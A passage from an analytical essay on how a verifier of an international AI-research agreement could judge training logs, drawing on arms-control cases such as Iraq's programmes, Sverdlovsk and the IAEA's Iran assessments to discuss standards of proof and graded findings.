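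Whatever the truth about the factory, it was a mistake to let so much depend on one sample that nobody else could check. A signed log would address doubts about handling, because a verifier could show that a suspicious file was the one the operator had recorded. But the file could have other uses. If a company's code contained one function from a forbidden training method, the verifier would still have to find out whether the company had ever run it and whether it also had an ordinary use.

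### Programmes that were missed

The opposite mistake, missing a real programme, can be at least as serious. In November 1990 American intelligence estimated that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because analysts had not detected a formal, coordinated programme. Iraq did have one, with several thousand staff. By early 1991 it was producing tiny amounts of enriched uranium, had a single working centrifuge and was designing a bomb. After invading Kuwait, Iraq planned to divert reactor fuel that international inspectors were monitoring and enrich it further for a first weapon.

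Those inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, to check the declared fuel, while scientists in other buildings there worked on enrichment. The weapons programme was officially called Petrochemical Project 3, a name that sounded harmless. Its main enrichment method separated uranium with large magnets. The United States had used this method during the Second World War and then abandoned it as inefficient, so foreign analysts were not looking for it. The centrifuge centre escaped both detection and bombing in the 1991 war.

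Analysts took the absence of evidence as reassuring, although they had looked in few places and mostly for methods they would have chosen themselves. An AI verifier might make the same mistake by searching the log for new optimisers and scaling ladders while a state improved its models by filtering text. The small-model experiments by Patel and Han suggest that overlooking the filtering would be a serious omission.

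The shock of 1991 helps explain why the tubes were misread. CIA analysts argued in 2002 that Iraq would build whatever centrifuge it could, even an outdated and inefficient one. That would have been a good assumption in 1990, but by 2002 it meant that a poor match between the tubes and a centrifuge hardly counted against the theory that they were meant for one. A verifier therefore can't draw a simple lesson from Iraq to be more suspicious or less.

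The Soviet Union hid a much larger programme behind civilian science. It signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially worked on medicines and vaccines. Some of that work was real, which made the cover hard to challenge, but the institutes also developed germs as weapons. Western governments suspected a weapons programme but learned its size only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one institute, defected to Britain in 1989.

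One cover story was especially successful. In 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, discussed the outbreak with Soviet doctors in the 1980s and found the meat explanation plausible. In 1992 he led a team to the city and found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory. By then President Yeltsin had admitted that the military was responsible.

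The mistake was believing a cover story because it fitted the general facts. Anthrax does spread through meat, and Biopreparat did make vaccines. A company with a real chatbot or search engine could give an ordinary reason for almost every job in a forbidden project. The verifier should check whether that reason also explains the details, as Meselson did with his map of Sverdlovsk. The verifier would have one advantage over Meselson, because an operator could not quietly remove entries from a signed log, whereas Soviet security officers had confiscated hospital records.

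UN inspectors in Iraq used import quantities to expose a false story. In 1995 they confronted officials with evidence that in 1988 Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium, the nutrients in which microbes grow, than its small civilian biotechnology industry could have used. After that, and after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, Iraq admitted producing 30,165 litres of biological agents. Before the 1991 war, American intelligence had estimated no more than 1,000 litres.

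### Where the comparison fails

A log contains far more detail than analysts had in any of these cases. The dispute over the tubes might never have started if the CIA could have read the records of the Iraqi committee that tightened the rocket's specifications. A verifier can also ask the operator to explain, whereas Iraq's explanations went to governments that had largely stopped believing it.

The cases also can't show how often either mistake happens. We know about false accusations because somebody eventually searched the ship or the country, and about missed programmes largely because of wars and defectors, so the cases don't include any programme that is still undiscovered.

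The biggest difference is that AI research has no counterpart to highly enriched uranium or a nerve agent. These substances have few peaceful uses, or none in quantity, so an inspector who finds them learns a great deal about a programme's purpose. Even in Iran, where governments argued for years over the aim of past nuclear research, inspectors could ask specifically about traces of enriched uranium. Failing to find such material can also help end a dispute, as it did with the Yin He.

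A verifier who opens the files behind a suspicious training job may find an optimiser, a collection of web text and a small language model. All three might belong to a forbidden project, a university course or a company's product team. The closest equivalent to enriched uranium is a finished model with unexpected abilities, but that evidence appears late and can have innocent causes. Disputes about AI research may therefore resemble the one over Iraq's aluminium tubes before the 2003 war, in which both sides accepted the tubes' measurements but disagreed about their purpose.

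## How sure must a verifier be before finding a violation?

Two governments may accept the same log and still disagree about the purpose of the work. Someone must then decide whether to ask another question, send inspectors or make an accusation, and choosing to wait for certainty can be a mistake.

A verifier that acts when there is no violation makes a mistake that costs C_false. If it does nothing when there is a violation, the mistake costs C_missed. With a probability of violation p, the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_false, and the expected cost of doing nothing is p × C_missed. Acting is therefore better when

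p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

The threshold is 90 per cent if a false finding is nine times as harmful as a missed violation, and 10 per cent if a missed violation is nine times as harmful as a false finding. From a base rate of 1 per cent, the verifier needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 891 to reach 90 per cent and 11 to reach 10 per cent.

One threshold can't serve every decision, because the cost of being wrong depends on what the verifier does. Suppose that missing a violation costs 100 units (all the costs here are invented):

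| Action | Harm if there was no violation | Cost | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for an explanation | An engineer loses an afternoon | 2 | 2% |
| Inspect the code and data | Trade secrets may leak | 11 | 10% |
| Impose sanctions | An innocent country suffers and may leave the agreement | 900 | 90% |

In the earlier examples, only 0.9 per cent of a good automated judge's flags were right, so a flag alone would not justify even a question. A scaling ladder meant a 17 per cent probability of a violation, which would justify an inspection. If an agent on the project also mentioned a frontier model, the probability rose to 83 per cent, which is still too low for sanctions. A verifier that punished 100 operators, each with a 90 per cent probability of having committed a violation, should expect ten to be innocent.

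A verifier who thinks superintelligence could kill everybody has good reason to inspect often, but not to accuse operators on weak evidence. If a missed violation is 1,000 times as harmful as a false finding, the formula puts the threshold for a finding at about 0.1 per cent. That is below the base rate, so the verifier should accuse every operator before opening any logs. The formula gives this absurd answer because it compares only accusing and doing nothing, and leaves out inspection, which would do less harm than either mistake. States that face repeated false accusations will also probably leave, and then nobody will read their logs.

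### Four ways of wording a finding

Official bodies that judge states rarely give percentages. They use set phrases, and the phrases differ a good deal in strength.

The strictest standards come from the International Court of Justice, which hears cases between states. In 1946, mines damaged two British destroyers off Albania and killed 44 sailors. Britain argued, among other things, that Yugoslavia had laid the mines with Albania's help. The court rejected this claim in 1949 because such a grave charge needed more certainty than the evidence provided. But it held Albania responsible on the narrower ground that Albania must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships. Since Albania controlled the coast and Britain could not investigate there, the court accepted indirect evidence, as long as it left no room for reasonable doubt.

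In Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia in 2007, the International Court of Justice required "fully conclusive" evidence. It would infer genocidal intent from a pattern of conduct only if nothing else could explain the pattern. Few AI logs would pass that test. Agent-0412's scaling ladder, for example, could come from work on a frontier model or from a product team choosing its settings.

Investigators at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) use a lower standard. In 2020 their team concluded that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine at Ltamenah in 2017. The team stressed that it was not a court and could not make a final finding of non-compliance. That left the next step to governments, which voted in 2021 to suspend some of Syria's rights in the organisation.

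The U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) distinguishes violations from compliance concerns. A "violation" is conduct that the government has determined to be contrary to a binding agreement. A "compliance concern" means that it has reason to suspect a breach, but "factual or legal uncertainty remains". The department finds Russia and North Korea in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, but reports only concerns about China and Iran. It says it still has difficulty distinguishing some of Iran's permitted public health research, drug production and biodefence from prohibited work. An AI verifier would often have to admit similar difficulty in telling permitted work from prohibited work.

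These are one government's judgements of other governments, many of them rivals, and readers can't check the classified evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised an earlier edition for offering little evidence.

When IAEA inspectors cannot resolve an inconsistency, they report it to the director general, who reports to the 35-state Board of Governors. Under Article XII.C of the agency's statute, the Board can find a state in non-compliance, call on it to remedy the breach and report it to the UN Security Council. The statute sets no standard of proof. The Board can also report a state under its safeguards agreement if the agency is "not able to verify" that no nuclear material has been diverted to weapons. This requires much less evidence, because the agency only has to show what its inspectors could not confirm.

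### Iran's detonators and computer models

The IAEA's assessment of Iran's past nuclear work is the closest precedent for judging AI research, because much of that work had civilian or ordinary military explanations. By 2011 the agency had extensive information, from other governments and its own efforts, indicating that Iran had worked on parts of a bomb. In July 2015 Iran and the agency agreed to settle the matter by the end of the year. Iran sent written explanations in August, the agency replied with questions in September, and experts met in Iran until mid-October. Director General Yukiya Amano reported the conclusions in December in the *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015).

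One question was about exploding bridgewire detonators, which are fast and precise. An implosion bomb needs many explosions around its core at almost the same instant, and Iran had fired several of these detonators within a millionth of a second of one another. Iran said it had wanted safer detonators after a series of accidents. It listed five accidents, but the agency found that their dates did not fit and that they had nothing to do with the detonator programme. Iran then listed six more whose dates did fit, though at least one did not seem to involve a detonator. Iran also said that its oil industry had needed such detonators from about 2007 to cut equipment deep in boreholes. The agency accepted that the industry uses them for this, but a need that began in about 2007 could not explain work done between 2000 and 2003.

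A related technique, multipoint initiation, sets off an explosive at many points at once. Other governments reported that Iran had built a hemispherical version, the shape a bomb would need, and tested it in 2003. They also pointed to a foreign expert who had spent much of his career in another country's nuclear weapons programme. Iran confirmed that he had been in Iran from 1996 to 2001, but said he was helping to make nanodiamonds. It showed devices for conventional munitions to the agency and denied any work on hemispherical ones.

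At the Parchin military complex, satellite pictures suggested that Iran had installed a large cylinder in 2000, possibly a chamber for testing explosives. The International Atomic Energy Agency asked to visit in February 2012. Later pictures appeared to show Iran covering the main building, replacing its walls, demolishing five other structures and scraping the ground. When Yukiya Amano, the agency's head, got inside in September 2015, there was no cylinder. Iran said the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives, but samples contained no trace of such chemicals. They did contain two particles of processed uranium, which the agency considered too few to prove anything.

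The agency worded each conclusion differently:

| Subject | Iran's explanation | The agency's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Detonators | Safety, and later oil wells | "characteristics relevant to a nuclear explosive device", with growing civilian and conventional military use |
| Multipoint initiation | Conventional munitions | Relevant to a nuclear device and to "a small number of alternative applications" |
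| Building at Parchin | Chemical storage | The evidence "does not support Iran’s statements on the purpose of the building" |
| Computer modelling | No modelling of nuclear devices took place | Iran "conducted computer modelling of a nuclear explosive device", though the work was incomplete and fragmented |
| Undeclared uranium production | All now declared | No indications beyond what Iran had declared afterwards |

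The agency is most direct about the modelling, because some of those calculations have no use except in designing a bomb. It says only that the detonators would suit a bomb, and an AI verifier could similarly say that nearly any new optimiser would suit prohibited work. The agency's conclusion on multipoint initiation is a little stronger because it says the technique has only "a small number" of other uses, and a technique has a higher likelihood ratio when fewer innocent projects need it.

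In the Parchin case, the IAEA rejected Iran's explanation without claiming that its own suspicion was right. It said Iran's building work had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify anything there. This was more careful than the approach of American analysts in Iraq's case, who had taken a denial as proof of guilt.

The agency concluded that Iran had carried out "a range of activities relevant to the development of a nuclear explosive device" as a coordinated effort before the end of 2003. Later work did not go beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and acquiring certain skills, and the agency found no credible indications of any after 2009. The conclusion about coordination is stronger than the section on Iran's organisations, which describes only a structure "suitable" for coordinating such work. The agency had also considered how well all the information fitted together, much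 as a verifier would judge a connected group of jobs. It did not explicitly state in the assessment that Iran meant to build a bomb. World Nuclear News' *IAEA adopts final assessment on Iranian nuclear program* reports that the Board adopted a resolution on the assessment that month and closed the matter.

### The finding of June 2025

The Iran case did not stay closed, because inspectors later found particles of man-made uranium at places the country had never declared, and from 2019 they asked for explanations. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, according to UN Geneva (2025).

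The IAEA's resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), bases that finding on Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly over undeclared material and activities at several sites. The Board also found that the agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons, but it did not find that Iran was building a bomb. The Board could therefore act on what inspectors had seen, such as unanswered questions and cleaned-up sites, without settling what the old programme had been for.

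Five days before the vote, Iran had claimed vindication in its reply to the director general's report of 31 May, on which the Board relied. *Iran says latest IAEA report attests to peaceful nature* (2025), from the state broadcaster Press TV, relays Iran's argument that a report without credible evidence of military dimensions confirms a peaceful programme. The inference is weak because inspectors could not get credible answers about the undeclared sites. It would be fair if they had been able to look everywhere.

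The two assessments also differ over uranium metal experiments at a Tehran laboratory between 1995 and 2000. In 2015 the agency said that a possible discrepancy of several kilograms was within measurement uncertainty. By 2025 it held that some of the material was still unaccounted for. An AI verifier should expect reversals like this and word its clearances so that they remain true after a later discovery, for example "No evidence of prohibited research in the files we examined" rather than "This project was permitted."

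### A small tremor at Lop Nur

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, said China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. *US accuses China of secret nuclear test* (Hansler and Atwood, 2026) quotes him as saying that China had hidden its tests by "decoupling", which means setting off the explosion in a large cavity to weaken the tremor. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes this as the first direct American accusation that China had broken its obligations as a signatory of the test-ban treaty. In 2019 the State Department had expressed only "concerns".

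Robert Floyd, head of the treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, replied the same day that its worldwide sensor network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the alleged test (CTBTO, 2026). Chinese diplomats quickly cited this in China's defence (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026). But the network can reliably identify only tests of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. If it would miss a smaller test nine times out of ten (an invented figure), the lack of a detection lowers the odds that one took place by only a tenth.

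Eleven days later, American officials gave a time and a magnitude of 2.75. Floyd then confirmed in a second statement (CTBTO, 2026) that sensors had picked up two very small events 12 seconds apart. They were far below the 500-tonne level, and he said nobody could assess their cause with confidence "with this data alone". Decoupling makes this harder by muffling the seismic signal. Liang cites an American scientific study that estimated a 20- to 40-fold reduction in rock, so a 300-tonne test could look like one of 8 to 15 tonnes.

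Outside experts did not settle the question either. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that watches for nuclear tests, told NPR (2026) that the ratio of different seismic waves was consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak and came from a single station, and he thought a natural event was still possible. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing conclusive in pictures of the site. The American wording had also softened by late February, when another official, Christopher Yeaw, was calling the event "a probable explosion", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). That is a weaker claim than a nuclear test, and even "probable" is disputed on the public evidence. The United States may have better evidence that it hasn't published.

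The most useful lesson for an AI verifier is about the lack of an inspection between suspicion and accusation. The treaty allows on-site inspections only once it is in force, and it still needs nine ratifications, including those of the United States and China, so nobody could inspect the site. The suspicion is affecting policy anyway. *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization* (Salem, 2026) reports that Yeaw used it in August to justify American preparations to resume testing.

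### A ladder of findings for AI logs

An AI agreement could avoid that gap by defining several findings in advance, each with its own evidence and consequences. The percentages in this sketch come from the invented costs above:

| Finding | Evidence needed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | A job outside the declared plan, or a suspicious pattern (at least 2%) | The operator explains in private |
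| Compliance concern | An explanation that does not fit the records, or a strong pattern such as a scaling ladder (at least 10%) | Inspectors read the code and data |
| Procedural breach | Proof that the operator withheld a file or ran an undeclared job | A deadline for putting it right |
| Prohibited activity | Code, data and re-run training that show the listed activity | A public finding, and an order to stop |
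| Prohibited purpose | Different kinds of evidence that agree, with innocent explanations tested and rejected (at least 90%) | Sanctions |

A procedural breach is a separate claim from a prohibited purpose, and a verifier can be almost certain of the breach while knowing very little about why the operator did the work. The Board found a procedural breach in Iran's case, and the court did something similar when it held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships.

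If the log shows agent-0412's ladder and the company cannot say which product it was for, the inspectors have a compliance concern. If they then read the code, find an unpublished optimiser and learn that the company never registered the work, they can report a procedural breach. To report a prohibited purpose, they would need more evidence, such as an engineer's instruction to prepare a frontier model and a later large job that used the result. They would also have to test the company's explanation.

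Deadlines for resolving questions matter as much as the level of confidence required. Questions to Iran stayed open for six years before the IAEA Board made its finding, and an AI project could finish in six weeks. But repeating an old question in several reports should not turn it into a violation. A verifier should need new evidence to move to a more serious finding.

### Who has to prove what

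In most courts, whoever makes an accusation has to prove it. Applied strictly, this rule would prevent an AI verifier from establishing a violation, because the operator controls access to the code, the data and the employees. Requiring the operator to prove its innocence would be worse, because no company can prove that it had no hidden reason for training a model.

A workable way to divide the burden is to require the operator to produce evidence, such as any file whose hash is in the log, and the verifier to prove the violation. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues departs from this by presuming that training above its limits has a forbidden aim.

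Refusing to produce a file is a procedural breach and also evidence about purpose. The strength of that evidence depends on how often honest operators refuse. If 60 per cent of operators with a forbidden project would withhold the code behind a scaling ladder, and only 2 per cent of honest ones would, a refusal has a likelihood ratio of 30 and raises the probability of a forbidden project from 17 to 86 per cent. If 20 per cent of honest operators would refuse, to protect trade secrets or military work, the ratio is 3 and the probability rises only to 38 per cent. Iran declined to discuss some of its explosives modelling on the ground that it was for conventional weapons, which could have been true. Secure rooms where inspectors can read code without copying it would give honest operators fewer reasons to refuse, which would make a refusal stronger evidence of a forbidden project.

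### Disputes in the draft agreement

Under Article XI of the draft, a state that suspects another of a violation can demand an explanation and, if unsatisfied, take the matter to the Executive Council. Article XII allows "protective actions" when there is credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence. States may use measures such as sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military force.

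Credible evidence sounds closer to the OPCW's reasonable grounds than to the court's conclusive proof, so the draft attaches a fairly low standard to its most drastic response. This is understandable, because the drafters think a missed violation could mean human extinction. But a false alarm that led one nuclear power to bomb another's data centres could kill millions of people, and the formula has to include that risk too. A suspicion based on a scaling ladder and an ambiguous plan should lead to an inspection, however frightening the possible project.

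The draft also lacks a neutral judge for the most important disputes. Scher and colleagues want each party to be able to verify compliance "to their satisfaction", but if the United States and China accused each other, the Executive Council would at first have no other members to judge the dispute. Each country would set its own standard of proof, probably requiring more evidence of its own violations than of its rival's. A panel of technical experts from other countries could at least publish what the log and the code show, even without the power to order anything.

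### When the evidence is clear

Even a well-supported finding does not determine what happens next. The IAEA Board's resolution of June 2025 left open when the Board would send its formal report on Iran to the Security Council, although the Institute for Science and International Security (2025) had argued that Iran's conduct warranted a referral. Israel attacked Iran the day after the resolution. A year later the Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, that Iran had still not remedied its non-compliance. That resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), again left the timing of the report open. By then inspectors had gone nearly a year without access to uranium they had previously monitored.

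Governments can have good reasons to hold back. A referral may end talks that are making progress, or drive inspectors out. They can also hold back because the accused is an ally. Russia repeatedly used its Security Council veto to protect Syria while chemical weapons investigators were reporting on attacks there.

Negotiators can shift this decision in advance but not remove it. Under the 2015 Iran deal, a participant could complain of serious non-performance, and UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not stop them from returning. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025 and the sanctions returned in September, though Russia and China refused to recognise them. An AI agreement could copy the idea for small penalties, such as suspending an operator's permission to run large training jobs until it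 hands over a missing file. For heavier penalties, the United States and China would each have to decide whether penalizing one forbidden project was worth losing the whole agreement.
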